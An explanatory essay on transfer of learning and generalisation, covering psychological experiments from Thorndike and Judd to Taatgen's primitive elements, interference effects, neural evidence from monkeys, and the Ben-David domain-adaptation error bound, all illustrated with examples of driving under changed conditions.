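# Shared subskills and separate tasks: what explains generalisation to new conditions

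## What does it mean for two tasks to share a subskill?

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one task has on learning or performing another. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, and engineers face it whenever they train a machine under one set of conditions and use it under others. When a learner copes well with a new task, the usual explanation is that the old and new tasks share a part, so the learner can reuse a skill acquired for the old one. How good this explanation is depends on how well we can say what a shared part is.

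In a written dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, gave a very easy case of overlap between tasks. He said that a system that is good at driving red cars is already close to one that drives blue cars, because the two problems have so much in common. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which most neural networks learn, would find patterns for the red car that are very close to those for the blue one. Hardly anyone would dispute this example, but tasks that differ in more than colour are harder to judge. Yudkowsky meant the example to bear on far more distant pairs of skills, such as proving theorems and acting in the world, and Ngo was not persuaded about those.

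### The basic terms

A *task instance* is one problem under particular conditions, such as driving this red car across this city on this dry morning. A *subskill* is an ability that a learner uses for part of a task and can use in other tasks too, such as judging the gap to the car ahead, which drivers do both in town and on a motorway. A *subproblem* is a part of the task itself. Two tasks contain an *identical subproblem* when the same solution works for part of both without any changes, as with stopping at a red light in a red car and in a blue one. They contain an *overlapping subproblem* when a solution to one helps with the other but needs changing or extending. For example, someone who can brake on dry asphalt knows most of what they need to brake in the rain, but has to start braking earlier.

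*Transfer* can be positive, zero or negative. It is negative when, for example, a driver used to a manual gearbox stamps for the missing clutch in an automatic. *Generalisation* is good performance on cases outside the training experience, such as driving safely through a junction for the first time. The two terms come from research with different rules about further training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers only systems that get no further training in the new conditions, whereas work on transfer generally allows some. (Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward.) A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in training and those in use, as when a company trains a self-driving car in Californian sunshine and sells it in Norway. A *factor of variation* is one way in which conditions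 can differ, such as weather, with values from clear to heavy snow.

"Outside the training experience" could refer to the system's experience or its developer's. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes situations new to the system from those also new to its developer. If an engineer who knows snow programs a rule for it, a self-driving car can handle snow the first time it drives in it, but much of that success comes from the engineer's experience.

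Kirk and colleagues put the notion of a task instance into mathematics with the contextual Markov decision process, a family of decision problems in which one variable, the context, picks out the instance and stays fixed while the learner acts. The context can alter the situations in which the learner starts, what it observes, how the world responds to its actions, and what earns reward. Let π be the learner's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and let R be the reward that the policy collects on average over a set of contexts. The generalisation gap is then

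GenGap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts).

A small gap between training and test performance does not by itself show that a policy generalises well, because a policy that acts at random does about equally badly in both sets of contexts. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend performance on the test contexts as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

### From a red car to a motorcycle

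In driving, "new conditions" can mean several kinds of change. In the scheme of Kirk and colleagues, a new location changes the situations in which the vehicle starts, weather and daylight change what it observes, the road surface changes how it responds to the controls, and the destination changes the reward. A driver may cope with one of these changes but not another.

The examples below start with driving a red car in a familiar, dry city and change one thing at a time. The judgements about them follow from the definitions and from common knowledge of driving, not from experiments. They assume a competent driver who can read both roads and maps.

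| Change to the starting task | Identical subproblems | Overlapping subproblems | New subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue paint | Steering, braking, reading traffic, finding the way | None | None |
| Unfamiliar city in the same country | Steering, braking, traffic rules, signs | Finding the way; anticipating local junctions and habits | None |
| Ice | Traffic rules, signs, finding the way | Braking, steering, choosing a speed and a gap | Judging grip; recovering from a skid |
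| Traffic on the other side of the road | Working the pedals, judging stopping distance, finding the way | Lane position, turns across oncoming traffic, where to look first | Almost none |
| Motorcycle | Traffic rules, signs, finding the way | Braking, cornering, predicting drivers who may overlook a small vehicle | Balance; steering by leaning |

Driving on ice has the same goal as driving on a dry road, but the physics is different. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) models friction this way. Each context changes how the world responds to an action, while the reward function stays the same. The agent never observes the context directly, so it has to infer it from what it sees happen. For the driver, this inference is a separate subproblem. Someone who has only driven on dry roads has never had to work out how much grip there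 is, because there was always enough.

Driving on the other side of the road adds almost nothing new to the task, but it may be the change that makes old habits most harmful. *An Enhanced Differential Grouping Method for Large-Scale Overlapping Problems* (2024) uses a distinction from mathematical optimisation that helps to explain why. The paper deals with problems whose parts have variables in common. The overlap is conforming when a common variable has the same best value in both parts, so work on one part contributes to the other. It is conflicting when the best values differ, so improving one part can make the other worse. A driver who goes from Calais to Dover can judge stopping distance as before (a conforming overlap) but has to change lane position (a conflicting one). Counting the parts two tasks share is therefore not enough to predict transfer, because the tasks may need opposite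 answers from the same part.

Kirk and colleagues assume that the set of available actions is fixed, though a context can change everything else about an instance. A motorcycle has no steering wheel, and no brake pedal where a car driver is used to finding it, so strictly speaking, riding one is not another instance of the same family of problems as driving a car. It does count as one if the actions are described more broadly, as "slow down" and "turn left".

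### The division of the task, and the way the learner solves it

Every entry in the table allows the same choice of description. Braking is the same skill on asphalt, on ice and on two wheels if we describe it as slowing down in time for a hazard. It only partly overlaps across them if we describe it as choosing when to begin and how hard to press. If we describe it as the pressure of the right foot on a pedal, it has no exact counterpart on a motorcycle with a hand-operated front brake. All of these descriptions are correct. Even driving and chess have a part in common if we describe it coarsely enough ("choose a good next move"), and with enough detail Monday's commute differs from Tuesday's.

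This difficulty arises in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses small grid worlds where an agent moves from square to square. Coarser descriptions of the agent's situation create more opportunities for transfer but make what transfers somewhat less valuable. The paper also presents three grid tasks that have no situations in common when situations are grouped by their outcomes. Two of the three nevertheless appear to contain the same subtask, because the situations in one can be paired with those in the other. The paper doesn't formally define this pairing, but it is enough to show that whether tasks overlap can depend on how their situations are described. Any mathematical measure of overlap therefore requires choosing a description first.

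Even once we have settled how to describe two tasks, whether they share a subskill still depends on how the learner does them. Consider two drivers who both reach the office every morning. One has memorised a single route, while the other finds the way by reading signs, street patterns and the flow of traffic. In a new city, the first driver can still work the pedals, but almost nothing they learned about finding the way carries over, whereas the second can use nearly all of what they learned.

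Written instructions for AI agents can fail in the same way as a memorised route. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) examines "skills", reusable guides that an agent builds up from practice on one type of task, and tests them on new instances of that type, such as new spreadsheets. Some of the guides that existing methods produced specified particular column names and an output file, and another required every run to create a summary file. Spreadsheet tasks do share subproblems, but these guides had recorded details specific to the practice tasks.

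In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models similar to the two drivers. The models were transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and they learned to predict the next turn of a taxi ride through Manhattan from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One model learned from shortest paths, another from random walks. On pairs of origin and destination absent from training, the shortest-path model gave a valid route 99% of the time. This fell to 69% when the researchers added detours by replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn, with a probability of 1% at each move. The random-walk model stayed at 99% under the same conditions, and 74% of its routes were valid when the chance of a detour at each move was 75%.

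The streets were the same for both models, so they cannot explain the difference. The cause is less certain, because the random-walk model was also trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the other model, and had roughly seventeen times as many parameters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) offers a closer comparison. It trains transformers on Manhattan taxi rides with different objectives. Training the network to predict its own next internal state yields both the most accurate reconstructed map and the best handling of detours, so changing the training objective was enough to change what carried over.

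A learner's design can make two tasks share a subskill even when their inputs share no features. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), a network succeeded on digits it had not met in training, although the training and test cases had no features in common. The network was convolutional, so it applied the same weights at every position, and whatever it learned at one position held at the others. A network with separate weights for each position would have had nothing to transfer. The paper concedes that a reader may fairly regard the idea as a convenient trick unless it works on a broader range of tasks.

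### Structure, representation and use

People who talk about a "shared subskill" tend to conflate three questions: whether the tasks share structure, whether the learner has represented that structure, and whether it uses the representation on the new task. Yudkowsky's remarks about driving red and blue cars address all three. He says the two problems have much in common, which is a claim about structure. He says gradient descent would find nearby patterns, which is a claim about what a learner comes to represent. He also says the red-car abilities come very close to blue-car abilities if the system's thinking is ever directed at driving a blue car, which is a condition about use.

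Two tasks can have the same structure without a trained system treating them the same way. Repainting a car doesn't change how it handles, but a camera-based driving system may have learned to rely on the colour of the bonnet at the bottom of the picture. Kirk and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests for this kind of problem, the Distracting Control Suite, which changes the colours of objects and the camera angle while keeping the control task the same. They note that policies often do badly in environments only slightly different from the one they trained in.

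People can have everything they need to solve a problem in memory and still fail to use it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave participants a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. According to the textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, 10% of people solved the puzzle unaided, 30% after reading the story, and 75 to 92% when they were also given a hint to use the story. The hint contained no part of the solution, so most of those who needed it must have already held the relevant structure, or something near enough to rebuild it, and not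 noticed that it applied. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the experiment and found that participants who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who had never seen it.

The Manhattan taxi models offer a parallel at the level of mechanism, though researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes that the random-walk model produced. The map contained streets with physically impossible orientations, and they concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the real one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the same model's internal activity instead of its routes. From this activity they could identify 99.6% of Manhattan's intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model uses this information, they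 changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether its next move was to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model made that move in at least one trial.

On their account, the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. The network has to represent thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their representations interfere with one another. When the signal for the current position weakens, the representation of a wrong intersection can take over, and the model makes a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible at the taxi's position. The signal weakens most after 60 or more moves with the destination still at least 20 moves away. Such states made up 0.1% of those in training and 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map. Strengthening the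 position signal, or removing the interference, substantially restored legal driving, which would be hard to explain if the map were at fault. This detailed analysis concerns the random-walk model, so it does not show that the shortest-path model, which often failed when detours were rare, has a map of similar quality.

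## What carries over when people move from one task to another?

Until about 1900, most books on teaching described the mind as a set of general faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and held that exercising a faculty strengthens it for every purpose. Psychologists call this doctrine formal discipline. If it is true, a child who works through Latin grammar will reason better about everything, just as someone who lifts weights can also carry heavy shopping. Transfer would then be so broad that it would hardly matter which task people practised.

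### Identical elements

In 1901, the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published a series of articles testing the doctrine. In *The influence of improvement in one mental function* (Woodworth and Thorndike, 1901), they tested six people on one ability, trained them in a closely related one, and then repeated the tests. One of the trained abilities was judging area by eye. Participants made one to two thousand guesses at the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after each one. With one exception, they improved less on other shapes than on shapes like those in the training, and some did not improve at all on the repeated tests.

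Accuracy was uneven even within the training range. One participant's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 but 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, one such jump could be chance, so the experimenters calculated how often chance would produce so many large jumps. Chance was not a credible explanation in four of the six series they examined. They concluded that "judging areas" is a set of separate habits, and that people can master one without mastering similar ones.

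When training did help with other shapes, the researchers looked for something specific that the learner had used on both the trained and the new shapes. For example, someone who knows what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can picture it and compare a triangle with it. The one participant who improved as much on the other shapes as on the trained ones had noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it on every shape.

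In a later article under the same title, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) described training people to mark every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. According to *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, a chapter on the history of transfer research, this practice helped more with pairs that shared a letter with the trained pair, such as *e* and *r*, than with pairs that shared neither letter, such as *a* and *n*.

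Thorndike based the theory of *identical elements* on such results. According to this theory, training in one activity changes another only through the elements, or subproblems, that the two share, and only by as much as those elements have changed. For example, addition helps with multiplication because multiplying consists largely of adding.

Evidence from schools mostly suggested that studying a particular subject did little to improve general abilities. In a 1916 experiment with 84 high-school botany pupils, one group practised observing and recording the details of plants. Compared with the others, this group gained about 34% on tests of biological observation and about 5% on tests of observation in general. In the 1920s Thorndike compared the gains in general reasoning that thousands of pupils made while taking different school subjects. The choice of subject had a small effect compared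 with the pupils' initial ability. He suspected that Latin had a reputation for improving thinking because pupils who were already good thinkers had taken it.

### Judd's underwater target

The best-known challenge came from Charles Judd in 1908. Boys in the fifth and sixth grades threw darts at a target under water. Water bends light, so the target was not where it appeared. Judd explained refraction to one group and left the other to learn by practice. With the target under twelve inches of water, both groups did about equally well. When he reduced the depth to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* reports Judd's conclusion that transfer depends on an abstract principle combined with practice, not on identical elements.

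Judd did not publish the number of boys or their scores, so his experiment cannot be replicated exactly. Two researchers in Cincinnati ran a similar experiment in 1941. Their darts bounced off the water, so they had ninety eighth-grade boys shoot an air gun instead. Thirty boys received no explanation, thirty read a short account of refraction, and thirty read the same account with an added sentence about the effect of depth. Each boy fired until he could reliably hit a target six inches underwater, then did the same with the target at two inches.

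| Explanation | Average shots needed at six inches | Average shots needed at two inches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| Refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| Refraction and the effect of depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

The Cincinnati researchers took this as support for Judd, and in one respect it is. Boys given the fuller explanation did better at the new depth than boys given none, by a margin that would seldom arise by chance. But they were already ahead at the first depth, though less reliably, whereas Judd's instructed boys had no advantage there. Knowing the principle seems to have helped the boys find where to aim at either depth. All three groups needed about three fewer shots at the second depth than at the first. Even boys who had never heard of refraction therefore transferred something, while in Judd's experiment practice alone carried nothing over.

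### Rules as elements

Neither Thorndike nor Judd could say how much transfer to expect between two given tasks. In 1985, Mark Singley and John Anderson proposed a way to calculate it. They complained that Thorndike had never made clear what an element was or when two elements were identical. As their element, they chose the *production rule*, an if-then step such as "if the light is red, then stop". To predict transfer, they wrote out the rules for each task and calculated the share the two tasks had in common, giving more weight to rules that people use more often.

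Suppose a driver changes to a car in which the stalks for the indicators and the wipers have swapped sides. The new car needs four rules on a short drive (all the numbers are invented):

| Rule in the new car | Uses on the drive | Same rule in the old car? |
|---|---|---|
| If the car ahead slows, press the brake | 20 | Yes |
| If a turn is coming, check the mirror | 8 | Yes |
| If the mirror is clear before a turn, push the right-hand stalk | 8 | No |
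| If rain starts, push the left-hand stalk | 4 | No |

Half of the rules are the same, but the driver uses them for 28 of the 40 steps, so the predicted transfer is 70%.

Singley and Anderson compared such predictions with the performance of students from a secretarial school, who were practised typists but had never used a text editor. The students spent three hours a day for six days making corrections marked on printed pages. They used three editors. ED and EDT were line editors, which show one line at a time and require typed commands to change it. The third, Emacs, shows a page on the screen. Some students used Emacs throughout, and others switched to it after four days with one or both line editors.

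The researchers scored transfer by how much of the benefit of practising an editor people got from practising a different one:

Transfer = (T₁ − Tₛ) / (T₁ − Tₚ) × 100%

Here T₁ is the time per correction for beginners on their first day with the editor, Tₛ is the time for people who have just switched to it, and Tₚ is the time on that same day for people who have used it all along. Beginners with ED took 115 seconds per correction. People who switched to ED after two days of EDT took 46 seconds, and those who had used ED from the start took 44. Transfer was therefore (115 − 46)/(115 − 44), or 97%.

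In *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, Taatgen (2013) compared the results with the predictions from shared rules and those of his own model. The figures cover the time people spent planning each correction, where most of the learning took place.

| Stage of the correction | Switch | People | Shared rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
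| Finding the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Finding the line | Line editor to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Changing the line | Line editor to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

(A score above 100% means that people who had switched did slightly better than those who had not.) Predictions based on shared rules ranked the pairs of editors in roughly the right order but underestimated transfer every time, by about 20 percentage points on average. The gap was largest for the move to Emacs. PRIMs' *Transfer Learning*, a page from Taatgen's modelling project, gives the transfer from a line editor to Emacs as 63%, and shared rules explain only about half of that.

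### Smaller elements

The example of the driver with the swapped stalks shows where the missing transfer might come from. In the calculation, "push the left-hand stalk" and "push the right-hand stalk" count as different rules, so indicating in the new car counts as wholly unfamiliar. Yet the driver already knows when to indicate and that it takes a push on a stalk, and only the choice of stalk has changed.

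Taatgen therefore breaks rules into smaller pieces in his primitive elements theory. He pictures the mind as a set of specialised modules for seeing, remembering and acting, which exchange information through a common workspace with a fixed number of slots. A primitive element either checks whether two slots hold the same item (or whether a slot is empty) or copies an item from one slot to another. It works the same way whatever the item is. His computer model has 1,188 checks, 504 copying operations and one further element that fetches the details of the particular task, such as which key to press.

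Learning a task then goes as follows. Suppose someone has to press with the ring finger on seeing the letter C.

1. The learner first memorises the instructions as a list of elementary steps. Check that there is something to see; copy it to memory as a question; when memory returns a finger, copy that to the hand.
2. At first the learner has to recall each step before carrying it out, which is slow.
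3. When two steps keep occurring one after the other, the learner merges them into a single larger unit. A new unit starts with a low priority and gains strength only if the same sequence keeps recurring.
4. Units merge with other units. The details of the task, here the letters and fingers, enter only at the end, so everything built before that point is free of content.
5. A final merger adds the details and produces a fast rule that works for this task alone. The general units remain available for other tasks.

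Transfer happens when a new task needs a sequence of steps that the learner has already merged. Taatgen's example is counting from 2 to 5 and then answering "Is a canary an animal?" To count, a person says a number, recalls the next one and checks whether it is the last. To answer the question, the person recalls that a canary is a bird, checks whether "bird" is the answer, and then recalls that a bird is an animal. Much of the sequence of checks and copies is the same in both tasks, despite their different content. Someone who has learned to count can therefore acquire the opening rule for the animal question in one merger instead of several.

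The same reasoning applies to the editors. To delete a line, users of all three read the instruction, check which stage of the work they are at, and send a keystroke to the hand, though the keystroke differs between editors. In Taatgen's model, anyone who has mastered this in one editor needs only one more merger to master it in another. His predictions in the table differ from the human scores by six or seven percentage points on average, a third of the error of predictions based on shared rules. Some of the improvement may come from the extra freedom of a more detailed model, since he built it to explain results published almost thirty years earlier.

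The theory also explains why more practice does not always bring more transfer. Taatgen (2013), in *Diminishing Return in Transfer*, modelled a 1991 experiment by Peter Frensch in which people solved sets of six equations. Some solved them in a fixed order, some in random order, and some repeated one equation many times before moving to the next. Everyone then switched to the fixed order, with one equation changed. After 25 rounds of training, the kind of practice made almost no difference. After 75 rounds, those who had trained in the fixed order were clearly ahead. Both the people and the model first learned things that helped in any order. In the model, early practice mostly builds the arithmetic sequences that all the equations share, and only longer practice builds the routine for moving from one equation to the next, which depends on the order.

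### When people do not notice what two tasks share

People who switch text editors are already fairly quick with the new one, and this transfer needs no insight. Gick and Holyoak's radiation problem does require insight, and a hint made even more difference when participants had memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* reports that 20% of these participants solved the problem without the hint and 92% with it. Reed and colleagues had found much the same in 1974 with two versions of a river-crossing puzzle. Solving one version did not make people faster or more accurate on the other unless the experimenters explained how the two were related.

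In *Transfer of Cognitive Skill*, Taatgen calls these cases semantic transfer and the text editor cases syntactic transfer. Semantic transfer requires a person to see that two situations mean the same thing, and people often fail to. In syntactic transfer, they reuse steps of a skill without having to notice any likeness. If he is right, the two sets of results do not conflict. A low score on the radiation problem is little help in predicting how fast a practised skill will carry over, and the high scores for text editors are no reason to expect people to spot a useful analogy.

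Gick and Holyoak's later experiments, from 1983, suggest what helps people notice that an earlier solution applies to a new problem. Participants read two stories with the same solution, wrote down how the stories were alike, and then tackled the radiation problem without a hint. Of those whose descriptions captured the idea of small forces converging on one point, 91% solved it, compared with 40% of those who captured part of the idea and 30% of those whose descriptions were poor. People who write good descriptions may simply be better at such problems, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that the description helped. Gentner and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2003 by assigning business students either to compare two cases of a negotiating strategy or to describe the cases without comparing them. Students who compared the cases were more than twice as likely to use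 the strategy later.

Telling people the principle was less effective than giving them examples. In the 1983 experiments, 66% of those who received only the principle found the solution, compared with nearly 80% of those who received stories. This limits what we can conclude from Judd's experiment, because the boys had both the principle and a target to practise on.

### Training the mind in general

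Formal discipline returned in a new form in the 2000s, when psychologists began to report that practice on demanding laboratory tasks improved performance on quite different ones. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues trained people on the N-back task, in which they follow a sequence and say whether each item matches the one a set number of places earlier. Scores rose on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. In 2009 Julia Karbach and Jutta Kray had people practise switching between two tasks, and found gains in memory span, in reasoning and on the Stroop test. (In the Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink in which a word such as "red" is printed, and have to ignore the word.)

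Other researchers did not find such effects. Taatgen, reviewing work up to 2013, cites several failed attempts to replicate the result of Jaeggi and colleagues, and a large study by Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010) that found no transfer. The evidence at that point did not support the general claim that memory exercises make people better reasoners.

Taatgen thinks the successes are real but reflect a learned strategy rather than an increase in mental capacity. In many tasks a person can either prepare for what is coming or wait and react to it. Preparing takes more steps, so it is harder to learn. Task switching trains people to prepare, because they lose less time if they already have the next task in mind when the picture appears. The habit then helps in the Stroop test, where people do better if they get ready to attend to colour. It also helps in a test where people count shapes in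 a series of pictures and then recall all the totals, because it leads them to rehearse the totals during the gaps.

On this account, training should carry over to another test only if the same strategy helps there, so someone who has learned to rehearse a list should gain little on a memory test that requires a different way of organising the material. That could explain why the results are so mixed. Taatgen's simulations don't establish this, because he modelled two experiments that had found far transfer and none that hadn't. A convincing account would have to explain both kinds of result.

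### Interference

Anyone who drives the car with the swapped stalks will sooner or later turn on the wipers when they mean to signal a turn. The share of rules that two tasks have in common cannot predict this kind of error. It runs from 0 to 100%, so it can predict that an old skill will help or have no effect, but not that it will interfere with the new task.

Experiments on memory from the first half of the twentieth century showed when old learning does harm. Participants learned a list of pairs, each with a cue and a response, and then a second list. If the second list had new cues but the same responses, the first list made it easier to learn, especially when the new cues were similar to the old ones. If the second list had the same cues but new responses, the first list made it harder to learn, especially when the new responses were unlike the old ones. Old learning does harm when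 a driver changes cars and an approaching turn, the same cue in both, now calls for the other hand. It does no harm when a driver brakes for a lorry after years of braking for cars, because the response is the same even though the cue is new.

Testing only the new task can miss damage to the old one. In one of these experiments, people learned pairs of nonsense syllables such as *toc–nem*, then further lists with the same cues but different responses, such as *toc–rul*. They learned the later lists no more slowly, and if anything slightly faster, because they were getting better at learning lists in general. But when they went back to the first list, they had become markedly worse at it. People whose later lists used different cues continued to improve.

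The blog post *Cognitive Legos* (2025) describes research that uses the same sequence of training on one task, then on a related one, then testing the first again. People range from "splitters" to "lumpers". Lumpers carry more over to the second task than splitters do, but then do worse on the first. Artificial neural networks behave similarly. The post gives no figures, so the size of the trade-off is unclear. Lumpers may use one set of parts for both tasks, which would explain the trade-off because any change to a part would affect both. The writer gives the example of their family's two cars, only one of which slows down by itself when the driver lifts off the accelerator. Each switch between them takes a moment's adjustment.

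Taatgen's model produces another kind of harm, in which the old skill strengthens an inferior strategy. In Karbach and Kray's experiment, the comparison group practised one task at a time, where waiting and reacting works well. The model learned this strategy and afterwards did worse on both the Stroop test and the counting test. People in the comparison group also became somewhat worse on the Stroop test, but not on the counting test, so the model was wrong about the latter.

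### Can the theory of identical elements be tested?

Thorndike's definition of identical elements was broad enough to cover Judd's result with the underwater target, which Judd thought had refuted the theory. Five years before Judd published, Thorndike had listed ideas of method and general principles among the most important identical elements. By that definition, the principle of refraction was an element common to both depths. By the 1920s, defenders of the theory were explaining Judd's result this way, treating the principle as a habit of language that the boys could use at any depth. But no experiment can count against the theory if any transfer is taken as proof of a common element and any failure to transfer as proof that there was none.

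Smaller elements make the problem worse in one way. Almost any two tasks involve checking and copying, so a theory built on these operations can accommodate transfer between almost any two tasks. Taatgen says his theory can explain the broad transfer that formal discipline promised. The theory has to get the amount of transfer right, but the modeller has some freedom to adjust that amount. Taatgen writes the list of steps for each task by hand, and their order has a huge effect on how much transfer the model produces. He limits this freedom by having the program reorder each new list to overlap as much as possible with the lists it already has, on the assumption that people also reuse whatever they can. He also set the speed of learning separately for each of his four main models, at values from 0.02 to 0.2, on the grounds that people start some tasks with more relevant experience than others.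 This is plausible, but a tenfold range makes it considerably easier to fit the data.

Researchers can test the theory when they choose the elements using evidence other than the transfer they want to explain. Singley and Anderson did this by taking their rules from other researchers' study of text editing. They calculated the overlap and found far too little to account for the move to Emacs, so the production rule failed the test as the sole unit of transfer. Taatgen's model can also fail, as the counting test showed, because it uses the same set of elements for every task and predicts actual response times. A harder test would be to publish the predicted transfer for a new pair of tasks before anyone has tried them.

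Brain recordings offer another independent check. Thorndike defined identical elements as mental processes that involve the same activity of brain cells, which nobody could observe in 1903. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded from the brains of monkeys trained to switch between three related tasks. According to *Cognitive Legos*, the monkeys judged the colour or the shape of an image and answered by looking towards one of two corners of the screen, with a different pair of corners in some tasks. Two tasks could therefore share the judgement or the way of answering without being the same.

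Tafazoli and colleagues looked for *subspaces* of neural activity that different tasks share. The activity of many neurons at one moment can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a subspace is a set of directions in that space along which the activity varies with, say, the colour of an image. The researchers found that the same subspaces carried the relevant information in different tasks, and that each task drew on the ones it needed. *Cognitive Control*, a review that describes a monkey experiment of this design, places the strongest sharing in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for controlling behaviour. The review also reports that people can follow a new combination of familiar rules correctly on the first attempt, and that a classifier trained to recognise the parts of a task from brain scans also recognises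 them in combinations new to the person.

This is better evidence for common elements than a transfer score, because the researchers can find the elements without first knowing how much transfer occurred. It doesn't show that sharing causes transfer, because the monkeys had been trained on all three tasks and the recordings show what their brains reused while switching, not whether learning one task had made the next one quicker to learn.

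Sharing is also not universal in the brain. Awan, Mushiake and Matsuzaka (2023), in *Non-overlapping sets of neurons encode behavioral response determinants across different tasks*, recorded from another part of the monkey prefrontal cortex, nearer the midline, during two versions of a reaching task. They found that largely separate groups of neurons encoded what determined the animal's response in each version. The two findings are compatible because they concern different regions and tasks. They also use different units, single neurons in one and patterns across many neurons in the other. Anyone looking for Thorndike's elements in the brain still has to decide how large an element is, as does anyone measuring task similarity in machine learning.

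## How can the overlap between two tasks be defined and measured?

Psychologists who wanted to measure how much two tasks share had to decide whether to count habits, rules or patterns of brain activity. Much of machine-learning theory avoids this choice by defining overlap by what a single solution can do in both tasks. If one rule, unchanged, gives the right response in both, the tasks overlap to that extent, whatever the rule's components.

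### Changed inputs and changed responses

New conditions can change the inputs or the correct response to the same input. A driver who moves from Marseille to Bergen meets more rain and more tunnels, but the right response to any particular view of the road is mostly the same. A driver who crosses from Calais to Dover may see a familiar view, such as an empty two-lane road, but have to drive on the left instead of the right.

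Statisticians write the distribution of inputs as p(x) and the distribution of correct responses to a given input as p(y | x). *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes guarantees for cases where only p(x) changes. A learner can then give more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions, so the Marseille driver would learn mainly from the few wet days. Reweighting cannot help the driver in Dover, because every French example of an empty road comes with the French response.

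### A bound on the error in a new task

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put both kinds of change into one inequality. They consider tasks with yes-or-no answers. The learner has plenty of examples with correct answers from a *source* task and wants to do well on a *target* task, for which it has few answers or none. It picks a rule h from a class of candidate rules, such as all those that a particular neural network can represent. For every rule in the class,

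ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the target error and the source error, the shares of inputs for which the rule gives the wrong answer in each task.
- d is the divergence between the two input distributions. To find it, take two rules from the class and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair of rules can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2. It doesn't depend on the correct answers.
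- λ is the error of the best single rule for both tasks. For each rule in the class, add its source error to its target error; λ is the smallest total.

When a researcher estimates d from a sample, the bound needs a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best single rule for both tasks. On the target task, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target inputs exceeds their rate on source inputs by at most ½d. On source inputs, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. The target error of h is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ½d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where the last two terms sum to λ.

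We can use λ to make the idea of an identical subproblem precise. λ is near zero if one rule in the class solves both tasks unchanged, and large if no rule does. This is an interpretation of the theorem, since Ben-David and colleagues introduced λ to express when a learner can hope to succeed on the target after training only on the source, and made no claims about subskills. They also assumed that inputs are independent, whereas a driver's actions affect what the driver sees next.

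### Blue paint and the other side of the road

Suppose a camera-based driving system chooses between left and right at each moment and never errs in the red car it trained in. Repainting the car blue doesn't change which choices are correct, so λ is zero as long as the class contains the correct rule.

The divergence can still be large. If the bonnet is visible, the class may contain two rules that agree whenever it is red and disagree whenever it is blue. Then d is 2, ½d is 1, and the bound allows the system to be wrong every time after the repaint. If the engineers crop out the bonnet, no rule can use its colour, d is zero, and the system must do as well in the blue car as in the red one. Two tasks can therefore pose an identical subproblem without any guarantee of transfer, because the guarantee also depends on which rules the learner can consider.

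Now suppose the system moves from France to Britain. Assume that the views are the same in both countries and that in 20% of them the right choice depends on which side of the road traffic uses. In each of those views, any single rule must be wrong in one of the countries. The best rule's error rates in the two countries therefore add up to 20%, so λ is 0.2. A system that makes no errors in France will make the wrong choice in 20% of British views, which is the maximum the bound allows (0 + 0 + 0.2).

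If the engineers add "side of traffic" as an input, λ falls to zero, because the rule "keep to the side that the input specifies" can be right in both countries. Real roads often supply this input, since oncoming cars and road signs show which side to use. For a system that can read these clues, λ is already small.

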